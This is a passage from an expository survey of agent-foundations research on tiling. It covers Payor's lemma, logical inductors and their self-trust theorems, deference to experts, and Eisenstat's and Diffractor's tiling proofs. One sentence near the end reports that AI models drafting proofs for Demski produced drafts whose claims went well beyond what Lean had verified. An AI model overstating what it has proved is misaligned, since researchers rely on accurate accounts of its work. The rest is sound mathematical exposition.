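Demski argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that reflective oracles would fail to capture the problem of Vingean reflection even if procrastination were not an issue. A parent that knew its successor's program could ask the oracle what the successor would do in every situation, so it wouldn't need abstract reasons to trust it.

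The oracles are still useful for studying other questions about self-reference. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses them to model an agent that has to learn from experience how it will behave. This makes sense if something might interfere with the agent's actions, as when radiation scrambles the commands of a robot that cleans up nuclear accidents. An agent like AIXI, which plans its future actions but doesn't predict them, would keep going back into the radioactive room because each time it would plan to behave properly there.

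But an agent that treats its own future actions as uncertain may trust itself too little. In Wyeth's example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. Its best plan is to jump in and swim. But after jumping it could choose to sink, and since it has never jumped before, it can't be sure that it won't. It may therefore stay on the shore and never learn that it would have swum. An agent that assumed it would follow its plan would jump, but it would also walk into the radioactive room.

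In a post, Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with nearly complete confidence in its own policy will act almost optimally. The post now carries a notice that the proof is broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. The choice between A and B raises much the same problem, and predicting what the agent will actually do doesn't solve it. Wyeth thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the argument, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

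### Payor's lemma

A result by James Payor may preserve a useful part of Löb's theorem while requiring less. Löb's theorem implies that if a theory proves □*x* → *x*, it proves *x*. Payor's lemma is:

If a theory proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it proves *x*.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes *x* to mean that everyone in a group cooperates. □*x* then means that the group verifiably cooperates. The group is trustworthy, in Critch's sense, if □*x* → *x*, so that it cooperates if it verifiably cooperates. The lemma therefore says that if a group will cooperate once it is verifiably trustworthy, it will cooperate. The proof is short:

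1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, simply because its second half is.
2. By necessitation and distribution, if *x* is provable, then □*x* → *x* is provable. In symbols, □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By assumption, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Together with step 2, this gives □*x* → *x*.
4. We have now proved □*x* → *x*, so by necessitation □(□*x* → *x*).
5. By the assumption again, *x*.

Step 3 shows that any sentence that satisfies the condition in Payor's lemma also satisfies the one in Löb's theorem, so the lemma proves nothing about PA that Löb's theorem couldn't. But its proof doesn't use positive introspection or a specially constructed self-referential sentence, so the lemma holds in many logics where Löb's theorem fails, such as the logic of belief in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*.

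Demski hopes to use Payor's lemma for cooperation between agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that both will. Löb's theorem implies that they find the proof and cooperate, even though the condition looks circular. With Payor's lemma, each program would instead cooperate if it could prove that the pair is trustworthy. Demski thinks this might make cooperation more robust.

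He has lost interest in using Löbian methods for tiling itself. In reply to a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, he says that probabilistic results seem strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to require a safety proof for every action.

Payor's lemma would have to work for probabilities to fit into this programme. It might, because step 2 needs only that a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, which is true of all coherent probabilities. But the agent would also have to be certain that its own probabilities obey this rule, and the reflection principle of 2013 doesn't guarantee that. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proposes a probabilistic version, but in an opening note its author stands by only some of the core intuitions. *Payor's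 Lemma*, an online reference entry last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalization as a possibility.

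## Logical induction and trust in one's later beliefs

Christiano and colleagues proved in 2013 that probabilities obeying their reflection principle exist, but gave no way to calculate them. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI presented an algorithm whose probabilities come close to having the self-knowledge that principle requires. They call such a process a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, revises them every day, and learns to trust the probabilities it will assign later.

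### Uncertainty about mathematics

Suppose a computer is about to print 0 or 1 and you don't know which. If the answer depends on a coin toss you didn't see, thinking won't help. But if the computer is checking whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, you could work out the answer yourself, given enough time. Until you do, you are logically uncertain, which means you know which calculation the computer is running but not its result.

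An agent is in this position whenever it can read its successor's code but lacks the computing power to run it. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is even, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, since in logic any sentence implies a true one. So you would have to be at least as sure that the digit is even as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating it.

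A sensible person would give a probability of about 10% that the 10^1,000,000th digit of pi is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a rule that separates sensible guesses like this from bad ones before anyone knows the answer.

### A market in sentences

Their rule treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An inductor that gives a sentence a probability of 70% has to buy and sell that sentence's shares at 70 cents. A deductive process publishes theorems over time. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most *n* characters.

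The traders are programs that decide each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* is at most some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³ steps. The amounts it trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't buy ten shares at every price below 50 cents and sell ten at every price from 50 cents up.

A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

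An inductor that priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever would fail. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem was published, gain 50 cents on each. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can't prove A or prove B, and A costs 20 cents and B 30 cents. A trader who buys one share of each pays 50 cents for a pair worth at least $1.

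The prices must therefore come to reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could use. For example, a slow program might plan a route across each of an endless series of numbered maps. Every route is safe, and running the program on a given map would prove that its route is safe, but this would take far longer than anyone has. An inductor will still learn to price "route *n* is safe" close to $1 by day *n*, long before the deductive process can confirm it. If no efficient trader can predict certain distant digits of pi, the inductor will learn to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents.

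Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten of the other properties, including self-trust, followed from that.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices at which they can't make much money:

1. It lists all efficient traders. Each entry is a program with a time limit, and a program that runs out of time doesn't trade that day.
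2. It gives each trader a budget. If a trade could lose more than the trader has left, the algorithm scales the trade down.
3. It combines the traders into a single trading firm. Trader number *k*, with a budget of *b* dollars, gets a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*). The firm includes every trader with every whole-number budget, but because the weights shrink so fast, it can never lose more than $2 in total.
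4. On day *n*, it looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

To prove that such prices exist, one can define a rule that raises the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough.

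The firm can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second and so on, for a total of at most $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would too, because it holds a fixed share of that trader's winnings and can lose only a limited amount on the rest. Since the firm's gains are capped, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### The self-trust theorems

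Write Pₙ(S) for the price of S on day *n*. Eₙ(X) is the inductor's estimate on day *n* of a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long calculation. (It averages the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/*n*", "X > 2/*n*" and so on.) Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences, and X₁, X₂, … descriptions of quantities, that an efficient program can write down. Finally, let *m* be a day later than *n*, given by a rule that lets an efficient trader recognize the day when it comes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove:

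- Expected future expectations: Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))
- No expected net update: Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))
- Self-trust: Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ))

The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero. 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ) is a gradual test of whether the later price exceeds pₙ. It is 0 when the price is at most pₙ, rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and stays at 1 above that. An efficient program has to supply the positive numbers δₙ and the probabilities pₙ, and the pₙ may also depend continuously on the market's prices.

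The first theorem is that the inductor's estimate today matches what it expects to estimate later. It won't keep giving a quantity a low estimate while expecting to give it a high one tomorrow. The second theorem is the same result for probabilities. The third is roughly that, conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above p, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of at least p now. In all three, the inductor reasons only about descriptions of its later estimates and probabilities, so it doesn't need to calculate them in advance.

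For example, let φ be "route 500 is safe", and suppose the inductor assigns equal probability to tomorrow's price of φ being 80 cents or 20 cents. By the second theorem, today's price should be about 50 cents. Let H be "tomorrow's price of φ will be above 70 cents", which also costs 50 cents today. Self-trust requires "φ and H" to cost at least about 0.7 × 50 = 35 cents. Dividing this by the price of H gives φ a probability of at least about 0.7 given H.

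Now suppose "φ and H" costs only 20 cents. The inductor would then give φ a probability of just 40%, even supposing that it will find φ 80% likely tomorrow. A trader could buy one share of "φ and H" for 20 cents and sell 0.7 of a share of H for 35 cents, leaving it with 15 cents.

- If tomorrow's price is 20 cents, H is false. Both kinds of share are worthless and the trader keeps its 15 cents.
- If tomorrow's price is 80 cents, H is true and the trader owes 70 cents. But "φ and H" is now worth exactly as much as φ, so the trader can sell a share of φ for 80 cents and use the share it holds to cover the sale. It ends up with 25 cents.

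The trader profits either way. In this example, similar trades would push the price of "φ and H" up to about 40 cents, because 80 cents is the only possible price above 70. If many prices above 70 cents were possible, the general guarantee would still be 0.7.

One such profit doesn't break the criterion. But if the inductor made mistakes of at least this size infinitely often, the trader could keep repeating the trade, with only one open at a time to limit its risk, and its winnings would grow without limit. So mistakes of any fixed size must eventually stop. Garrabrant and colleagues use much the same argument to show that prices settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

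The gradual test matters for sentences such as "on day *m*, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so the inductor should assign it a probability close to zero conditional on that price. It should assign about 50% conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents. A sharp threshold would require the inductor to trust its later price even when that price proves the sentence false. A trader can't profit from the case where the price is exactly 50 cents, because its trades have to change gradually with the price.

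Self-trust is of little use if the later prices are bad, but Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the inductor is well calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose a list of sentences can be generated efficiently and the theory can prove or disprove each one. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges as the list grows, it converges to about 80%. The proportion may never converge, for instance if the list consists of ever longer runs of sentences and the truth of each run depends on a single unpredictable digit of pi. The inductor can then look very badly calibrated for long periods, even though 50% was a reasonable guess for each sentence.

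### Why Löb's theorem does not rule this out

In *Logical Induction*, slides for a talk on the algorithm, Critch (2016) lists self-trust among things that are more feasible than one might think. Löb's theorem still limits what PA can prove, but the inductor only has to price sentences about its later prices well, rather than prove in PA that those prices are reliable.

The old rover needed a guarantee that whatever its successor proved would be true. A logical inductor instead treats a high probability assigned by its later self as strong evidence. Its estimate of how strong that evidence is can be slightly wrong on any given day, and these errors disappear only in the limit.

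The inductor's knowledge of its own prices is also approximate. It learns to be nearly certain that today's price lies in an interval if the price is clearly inside, but not necessarily if the price is right at the edge. Löb's argument therefore fails at the positive introspection step, as it does in the 2013 system. The inductor can become nearly certain that if tomorrow's price of 0 = 1 is at least 90 cents, then 0 = 1, without coming to believe that 0 = 1.

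### Belief in its own consistency

The self-trust theorems assume that the theory behind the deductive process is consistent. An inductor that draws on PA can learn much of this. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as *n* grows. The inductor can come to trust ZFC in the same way, if ZFC is consistent, even though ZFC is stronger than PA.

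A program that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do as well on these tests, but it would trust inconsistent theories for a very long time. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to price "theory *n* is inconsistent" close to $1 by day *n*, even when the shortest contradiction is far too long to find.

The sentence "PA is consistent", with no limit on the length of proofs, is different because PA can neither prove nor refute it. Its price settles strictly between $0 and $1 and needn't be high. For any length you name, the inductor can therefore be almost sure that no proof up to that length produces a contradiction, while remaining unsure whether some longer proof does. Fallenstein's chain of theories similarly let a rover verify any finite number of generations but not all of them together.

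### What the theorems leave out

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe the inductor's trust in its own reasoning as strong. It is broad in scope, covering every sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, but it is guaranteed only in the limit, and no program can calculate how long you would have to wait for it to hold.

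To see why, suppose a program could take any sentence and compute deadlines by which its price would stay above 90 cents, 99 cents, and so on, if the sentence were provable. You could then find out whether the sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. You would eventually either find a proof or see the price miss a deadline, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of a theory like PA, so no program can compute these deadlines.

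An inductor would still meet the criterion if you replaced its prices for the first million days with nonsense. So an agent that has to decide today whether to switch on a successor gets no guarantee about today's prices. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues hope it will inspire practical methods, as other idealized theories of prediction have.

The theorems are about beliefs, and the inductor doesn't choose actions or even which sentences to consider. To choose between two actions, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took the one it will reject. Once the inductor has learned what the agent will do, it assigns the other action a probability close to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that the inductor's beliefs about what would happen in such cases are reasonable. A later, limited tiling theorem addresses the step from beliefs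 to actions.

Trust in later beliefs also does not ensure that the button gets pressed. If the deductive process can never refute "somebody will eventually press the button", the price of that sentence stays above zero forever, even if nobody ever presses the button. No trader can exploit the market by betting against the sentence, because somebody could always press the button later.

The theorems also cover only a successor that is the same inductor with more time and more theorems. The trade in the example works because the trader can buy and sell in the same market on both days. A second inductor would have its own market, so traders in the first market could bet on what the second one's prices would be but couldn't sell shares at those prices.

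### Deferring to somebody better informed

Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984: if you suppose you will later give a claim a probability of *r*, you should give it a probability of *r* now. The inductor's self-trust is an approximate version of this principle. Philosophers have also studied trust in other people's beliefs, and the same rule can apply to an expert, whose probabilities you would adopt once you learned them.

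*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rule is too strict for modest experts, who aren't certain what their own probabilities are or should be. If you suppose that an expert has particular probabilities, you are certain that she has them, but a modest expert isn't, so you can't adopt all of her opinions. A logical inductor is modest because it knows its own prices only approximately.

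A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned what her own probabilities were. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Their example can be restated with a weather forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance whenever it will be dry and 20% whenever it will rain. You both know the pattern, but she doesn't know which forecast she has made. If she learned that she had given rain 80%, she would conclude that it will be dry, and you would agree. You therefore satisfy the repaired rule, although you would be foolish to follow her forecast when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

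Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means you would rather have any decision made with her probabilities than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called total trust, which requires that, for any quantity X and any number *t*, your estimate of X is at least *t* if you suppose that the expert's estimate is at least *t*.

A bet illustrates the connection with decisions. Let X be the amount you would win, and suppose the expert accepts if she expects to gain. By total trust with *t* = 0, you expect to gain when she accepts. Applying the condition to the opposite bet shows that you would not expect to gain when she refuses. Letting her decide is therefore at least as good as always accepting or always refusing.

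The inductor's self-trust theorem has the same form as total trust, with X equal to 1 if a sentence is true and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version for other quantities, again with a gradual threshold and only in the limit.

Total trust doesn't require an expert to be perfectly calibrated. An online post, *local trust*, gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure but whom you should still let choose for you. Suppose she assigns claims probabilities of 0%, 75% and 100% equally often. She is right whenever she is certain, but only 70% of the claims she gives 75% are true. If a bet is worth taking only above 72%, she makes a small mistake by taking it when she says 75%, but her correct choices when she is certain more than make up for it.

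All this assumes that the expert wants what you want. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that trusting someone's beliefs is no longer equivalent to trusting their decisions when their values differ from yours. Whether to delegate to an AI system then depends on how accurate it is, how closely its values match yours and how much more it can do, so imperfect alignment may sometimes be good enough.

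### When should one inductor trust another?

Demski is now trying to combine these ideas. According to MATS, one inductor in his model represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and he wants to find out when the first should trust the second. He has made the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority so that he can model something closer to what happens at AI companies. Another MATS description of his research starts with the simpler case of an agent trusting itself.

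Garrabrant and colleagues offer an analogy that suggests how one inductor might begin to trust another. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced many results without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, after verifying enough of them, could reasonably believe the next one before checking it. An inductor similarly learns to believe the output of any efficient program that produces only provable sentences. But the program has to be efficient by the inductor's own standard, so the inductor could produce the same sentences itself and lacks only the time to prove them. A much smarter successor would reach conclusions that its parent couldn't generate.

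In *what comes with cheap math*, Demski describes work with Anson Berns on translating the results of Dorst and colleagues into logical induction. This gives them an abstract criterion for trustworthiness, which they use to test proposals for building trustworthy systems. Berns has worked mainly on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

They have done much of the work with AI models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, which draft the arguments and check proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Demski several times found large gaps between the claims in a draft and what Lean had verified. He has released the chats and notes so that others can join in, but wants to understand the results and write them up himself before presenting them as finished. He points out that Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the assumptions describe the world well.

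Demski also lists limits that would remain even if every result held up. The model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and does not account for self-fulfilling predictions. It addresses only outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right objective, and leaves open whether training would make the system pursue that objective.

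## A limited tiling theorem for logical inductors

A logical inductor learns to trust its later estimates, but it doesn't choose actions. An agent that uses one to make decisions could choose to hand its controls to another program for a while. Sam Eisenstat proved that, under one strong assumption, such an agent eventually stops expecting to gain from this, provided that the other program is simple and the handover is short. *Tiling Agents*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, dates the write-up to 14 June 2018. Its author, who posts as Diffractor, examined where the proof fails when one tries to strengthen it and listed nine obstacles to a general result.

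### A rover with two actions

Suppose a rover either drives or stays parked each day. Its utility is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of these choices, with values between 0 and 1. The function must also be continuous, meaning that for any margin of error, some finite number of early choices determines the utility to within that margin. Goals that discount the future meet this condition, but the button agent's goal does not. The theorem therefore avoids the procrastination paradox by excluding goals like the button agent's, much as Fallenstein suggested for reflective oracles.

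Each day the rover uses its inductor to estimate the utility of driving and of staying parked, assuming in both cases that it will make all later choices itself. It then takes the action with the higher estimate. To make this work, Eisenstat's setting changes two details:

- The inductor's traders receive a list of the rover's past actions. After 100 days there are more than 10^30 possible histories, each with its own sentences about utility. Without the list, the traders might never find the sentences about the history that really happened, and the inductor would have no reason to price them well.
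- The utility is rescaled every day. With discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything the rover does from day 20 onwards can change the total by only about two millionths. The estimates for any two plans would then converge even if the rover always chose the worse one, and a theorem about the limit would be trivial. The rescaled utility compares each action with the one the rover actually takes, and divides the difference by a bound on how much could still be at stake.

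### What the theorem states

The rival is a program B that quickly calculates an action from the number of the day and nothing else. It could be a timetable, such as "drive on even days and park on odd ones". Write *p* for the actions so far and Eₜ for the inductor's estimate on day *t*. U(*p*, *a*) is the rescaled utility if the rover goes on choosing for itself, and U(*p*, *b*, *a*) is the rescaled utility if it follows B for a fixed number of days, *c*, and then chooses for itself again. The conclusion is:

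Eₜ(U(*p*, *a*)) ≳ Eₜ(U(*p*, *b*, *a*))

Like the self-trust theorem, this theorem holds only in the limit. In the long run, the rover expects no advantage from handing control to the timetable for *c* days.

The assumption is that the rover's estimate for "I take whatever action I take today" converges to its estimate for the specific action it takes. If it is about to drive and its estimate for driving is 0.7, its estimate for "whatever I do" should also be 0.7.

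This assumption is nearly trivial for the rover's real history. If the two estimates kept differing, a trader could usually buy at the lower one, sell at the higher one, and profit once the rover had acted. But the assumption must also hold for imagined histories, which change any of the rover's last few actions and keep the rest of its real past. In these too, the rover's estimate for "whatever I do" must converge to its estimate for the action it would then choose. The number of imagined histories doubles with every day added to *c*, and an efficient program must be able to compute a limit on how slowly the errors shrink.

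### From one day to several

The proof starts with a single day, on which B would park and the rover will drive:

1. By the assumption, the rover's estimate for "whatever I do today" is close to its estimate for driving.
2. The rover drives because its estimate for driving is at least as high as its estimate for parking.
3. The rover can run B and see that B would park. Since "B's action today" and "parking" are provably the same, the inductor's estimates for them converge.

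So letting B choose today looks no better to the rover than choosing for itself. Over two days, the rover has to compare letting B choose on both days with letting B choose today and then choosing for itself tomorrow.

4. By the theorem about expected future expectations, the rover's estimate for each plan today is close to the estimate it expects to give that plan tomorrow.
5. Tomorrow, in a history where B chose today's action, steps 1 to 3 would apply again. The rover would see no advantage in letting B choose a second time. (The rover won't really have followed B, which is why the assumption has to cover imagined histories.)
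6. The rover therefore expects to rate its own choice tomorrow at least as highly as B's, and it can adopt this ranking today.

So letting B choose on both days is no better than letting B choose only today, which is no better than letting the rover choose on both days. The same argument extends the result to three days, four days and so on, up to the limit set by the assumption. Diffractor noted that one detail still needed a rigorous check, namely how fast the estimates in the later steps converge.

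The rover knows only that tomorrow it will take the action with the higher estimate, and it does not have to predict which action that will be. In this respect the proof meets the standard for Vingean reflection, because the rover reasons about its later choice using the rule that produces it.

### Rivals simple enough to simulate

The proof requires the rover to be able to work out the actions of its rival, B, because applying its own decision rule tomorrow takes a history that lists explicitly what B did today. This is easy if B is a timetable. If B is a navigation program that looks at the terrain before it decides, the rover would have to simulate a week on Mars as well as the program to find out what B would do next week. The rover also can't work out B's actions if B consults the rover's own future prices, because the rover doesn't yet know those prices.

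Diffractor called this a severe restriction that avoids almost all the hard parts of tiling. The theorem compares the rover only with programs that it could run itself and whose advice it could follow. Similarly, a proof that Deep Blue would not replace its search with a fixed list of moves would be reassuring, but we still wouldn't know whether Deep Blue would accept a stronger chess program.

The restriction arises because the proof replaces every "whatever B does" with a particular action. The starting assumption similarly requires the rover's "whatever I do" to be worth the same as one specific action in every imagined history. An agent might reasonably trust its later self without being able to make this match each time. Diffractor concluded that a proof that compares the agent's actions with a rival's day by day probably can't be made general.

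### Actions the agent has never tried

Other obstacles would remain even with a better proof. For example, an agent gets no feedback on actions it doesn't take. If a rover wrongly believes it would get stuck in sand, it will avoid sand and never discover its mistake.

This problem is milder in Eisenstat's setting because the rover has an explicit formula for its utility. It can calculate what it would have scored on past days if it had driven instead of parking. This prevents errors such as taking a $5 note instead of a $10 one because it has never taken the $10 and believes that doing so would turn out badly.

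But the formula takes only the rover's actions as input, so it can't properly represent a world in which somebody has predicted those actions. In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, the rover would recalculate its payoff for each round with the contents of the closed box unchanged. Taking both boxes would always pay more, so the rover would learn to take both. The setting therefore builds in causal decision theory, which fails to tile in Newcomb's problem, and leaves out many of the cases where it is hardest to say whether an agent would want to change itself.

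The usual alternative is to estimate utility conditional on the agent taking certain actions. An inductor would do this by dividing the price of "these actions and a good outcome" by the price of "these actions". If all sequences of twenty actions are equally likely, each has a price of about a millionth of a dollar. An error of half a millionth of a dollar in the price of "these actions and a good outcome" would then change the estimate by a half. The estimates are especially poor for actions the agent never takes, such as those of a rival it has not followed.

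Changing one's own code is particularly difficult because an agent that has never run the new code has no experience of what follows. The theorem deals with a small part of this difficulty by assuming that the rover's judgement would still be sound after the timetable had controlled it for a few days, in a situation that the rover's own decisions would never have led to.

### An agent that forgets

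The rover must also remember everything it has done. Diffractor considered an agent that keeps an explicit record of recent actions and describes all earlier ones as "whatever I did, being the kind of agent I am".

Say the rover remembers the last ten days and is considering following the timetable for a month. By day 20, it would remember following the timetable only from day 11. It would describe days 1 to 10 as its own choices, and so would evaluate a history in which it handed over ten days later than it really did. The rover could not use that evaluation now, because it is considering a different history. For such an agent, the proof works only for about as many days as the agent remembers.

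This problem is general, because the self-trust theorems for logical inductors concern a later self that has seen more theorems and lost no information. If the later self has predictably thrown away information, there is no guarantee that an agent should defer to it.

Describing the past as "my own actions" creates a separate problem for an agent that changes its code, because the phrase could come to refer to what the new code would have done. This can be fixed by defining the first action as whatever the first version chose, the second as whatever the second version chose, and so on.

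### Environments that punish a prediction

The assumption behind Eisenstat's theorem is false in an environment that simulates the rover each day, gives a score of 0 to the action it predicts, and gives 1 to the other action. The rover scores 0 whatever it does, and it learns to expect this. But it can't tell in advance which action will score 0, so it estimates 1/2 for both driving and parking. No trader can profit from the gap between these estimates and the expected score of 0 by selling both, because one of the two actions would have scored 1.

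A cleverer proof wouldn't help, because the old rover can be right to want a rewrite. If the environment keeps simulating the old code after the rover has rewritten itself, the new code could take the unpunished action every time. Demski and colleagues conclude that any tiling theorem seems to need the assumption that the environment is fair, since an unfair one could punish agents for tiling.

### The receding island

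The theorem covers only a fixed number of days, *c*, because the result might not hold if *c* grew as the rover gained experience. A longer period brings in more imagined histories, each with its own pair of estimates that must converge, and some pairs may take much longer than others. Suppose the rover needs one more pair each day, and pair number *n* takes 2^*n* days to become accurate. Pair number 20 will be ready after about a million days, when the rover will need about a million pairs. The rover may never reach a day when all the estimates it needs are good enough.

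Diffractor compared this to swimming to a distant island that keeps receding. You may be sure that anybody who kept swimming would get there, and still stay on the beach because you don't fully trust yourself, at each moment, to keep going rather than decide for some unknown reason to drown. Even if you are 99% sure of continuing after each stroke, your chance of completing 500 strokes is below 1% if the doubts are independent.

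Wyeth's swimmer stays on the shore for much the same reason, though its doubt comes from never having jumped in before. The agent here can have plenty of experience, but it learns to trust itself only approximately, and the proof uses that trust once per step. Errors can accumulate in any proof that works step by step in this way. Diffractor tried to find a proof that requires looking only one step ahead, which might avoid this problem.

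### Copying the rival's next move

In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, posted in August 2018, Diffractor considered an agent that chooses an action and a successor program at each step. The successor will then choose the next action and its own successor. The agent picks the pair with the highest expected utility, on the condition that it takes that action. Diffractor wanted to show that such a maximizer would always choose another maximizer as its successor, and made four assumptions:

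- The expected utility of "whatever I do" equals that of the specific action the agent takes. This is Eisenstat's assumption again, but as an exact equality and without the imagined histories.
- The environment is fair, in the sense that learning that the agent will take a certain action is never bad news about what that sequence of actions is worth.
- Before the next maximizer chooses, it can calculate what any rival program would do, and it can choose the same successor as the rival.
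- If the agent supposes that some fact is true, its estimate of the utility equals the estimate it expects to make at the next step, supposing the same fact.

To illustrate the need to copy rivals, Diffractor described an environment that rewards you for doing the hamster dance. You think you remember the steps but aren't certain, and another program knows them perfectly. Letting that program move may look better than any move you could make, so you have a reason to hand over control. But if you can calculate its next move, you can make that move yourself and keep control.

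The proof makes the same point about successors:

1. Suppose that handing over to a rival looks strictly better to the agent today than handing over to another maximizer.
2. Tomorrow, a maximizer could calculate the rival's action, take it, and choose the rival's successor. In a fair environment, this would be worth as much as having the rival in charge.
3. The maximizer would do so unless it had found something at least as good. By tomorrow's estimates, the maximizer is therefore at least as good as the rival.
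4. Today's agent can prove all this in advance. By the fourth assumption it must rank the two the same way today, which contradicts step 1.

The agent doesn't need to know today what the rival would do, as long as its successor will be able to find out in time. This improves on Eisenstat's theorem, which required the agent to work out the rival's whole sequence of actions. It also suggests that some of the earlier obstacles came from the method of proof. The agent no longer has to evaluate long sequences of actions, because it can copy a promising sequence one move at a time and can still change its mind. It also doesn't have to use causal decision theory. In the environment that punishes predictions, an agent that conditions on its own action expects a score of 0 from both driving and parking, the same as it expects from "whatever I do".

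That environment is still unfair, however, and Diffractor thought no proof could remove an agent's incentive to rewrite itself there. Forgetting is also still a problem, because the fourth assumption probably fails for a successor that has lost information. And the maximizer has to be powerful enough to run every rival on its list, so the proof doesn't show how an agent could trust a successor whose next move neither it nor another maximizer could calculate.

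The fourth assumption is also doubtful in itself. Suppose a coin has been tossed and the utility is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Conditional on heads, you expect a utility of 1. But if nobody will show you the coin by tomorrow, then even conditional on heads, you expect tomorrow's estimate to be 1/2. The assumption holds in this example only if you will learn the result in time. A commenter objected that a logical inductor may never become certain of a true sentence that its theory can't prove. Diffractor replied that the proof uses the assumption only for facts about which action the agent took, and the agent will know these by the next step. Later in the exchange, Diffractor expressed less confidence in the assumption.

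Exploration, the practice of occasionally trying an action that doesn't look best, creates a further difficulty. An agent that explores won't always take the best option it knows of, so step 3 fails. But without exploration, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes can become nonsense, and the proof requires those estimates to be sensible.

Finally, the proof relies on exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies even the plausible ones only in the limit. Looking one step ahead might keep small errors from accumulating, but Diffractor did not prove that it does. Diffractor also did not know how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox. Diffractor invited readers to look for serious problems and accurately described the attempt as preliminary in the post's title.

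In *Seeking Collaborators* (November 2024), Demski still described Eisenstat's theorem as the limited tiling result available for decisions based on logical induction. He hoped to improve on it considerably with updateless decision theory, and thought this area had the clearest open problems and the easiest new theorems to find. But he could imagine researchers solving it completely without learning much about when people should trust AI systems, because he thought it mainly concerned trust between AI systems whose values were already fully specified.

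## Tiling theorems for updateless agents

By 2024 hardly anybody was still working on tiling. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become pessimistic about this kind of research producing significant results in time because AI was advancing so quickly. Demski decided to carry on independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he names tiling as his main research programme and says he wants to work more openly, because he thinks secrecy slowed MIRI's research by depriving it of feedback.

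In November, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts who was still active. He used *Seeking Collaborators* to recruit for AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and four students joined him from January to April 2025: Hanna Gabor, Norman Hsia, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport. Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, which came out that March. When the camp ended, Demski and colleagues planned to keep meeting every week.

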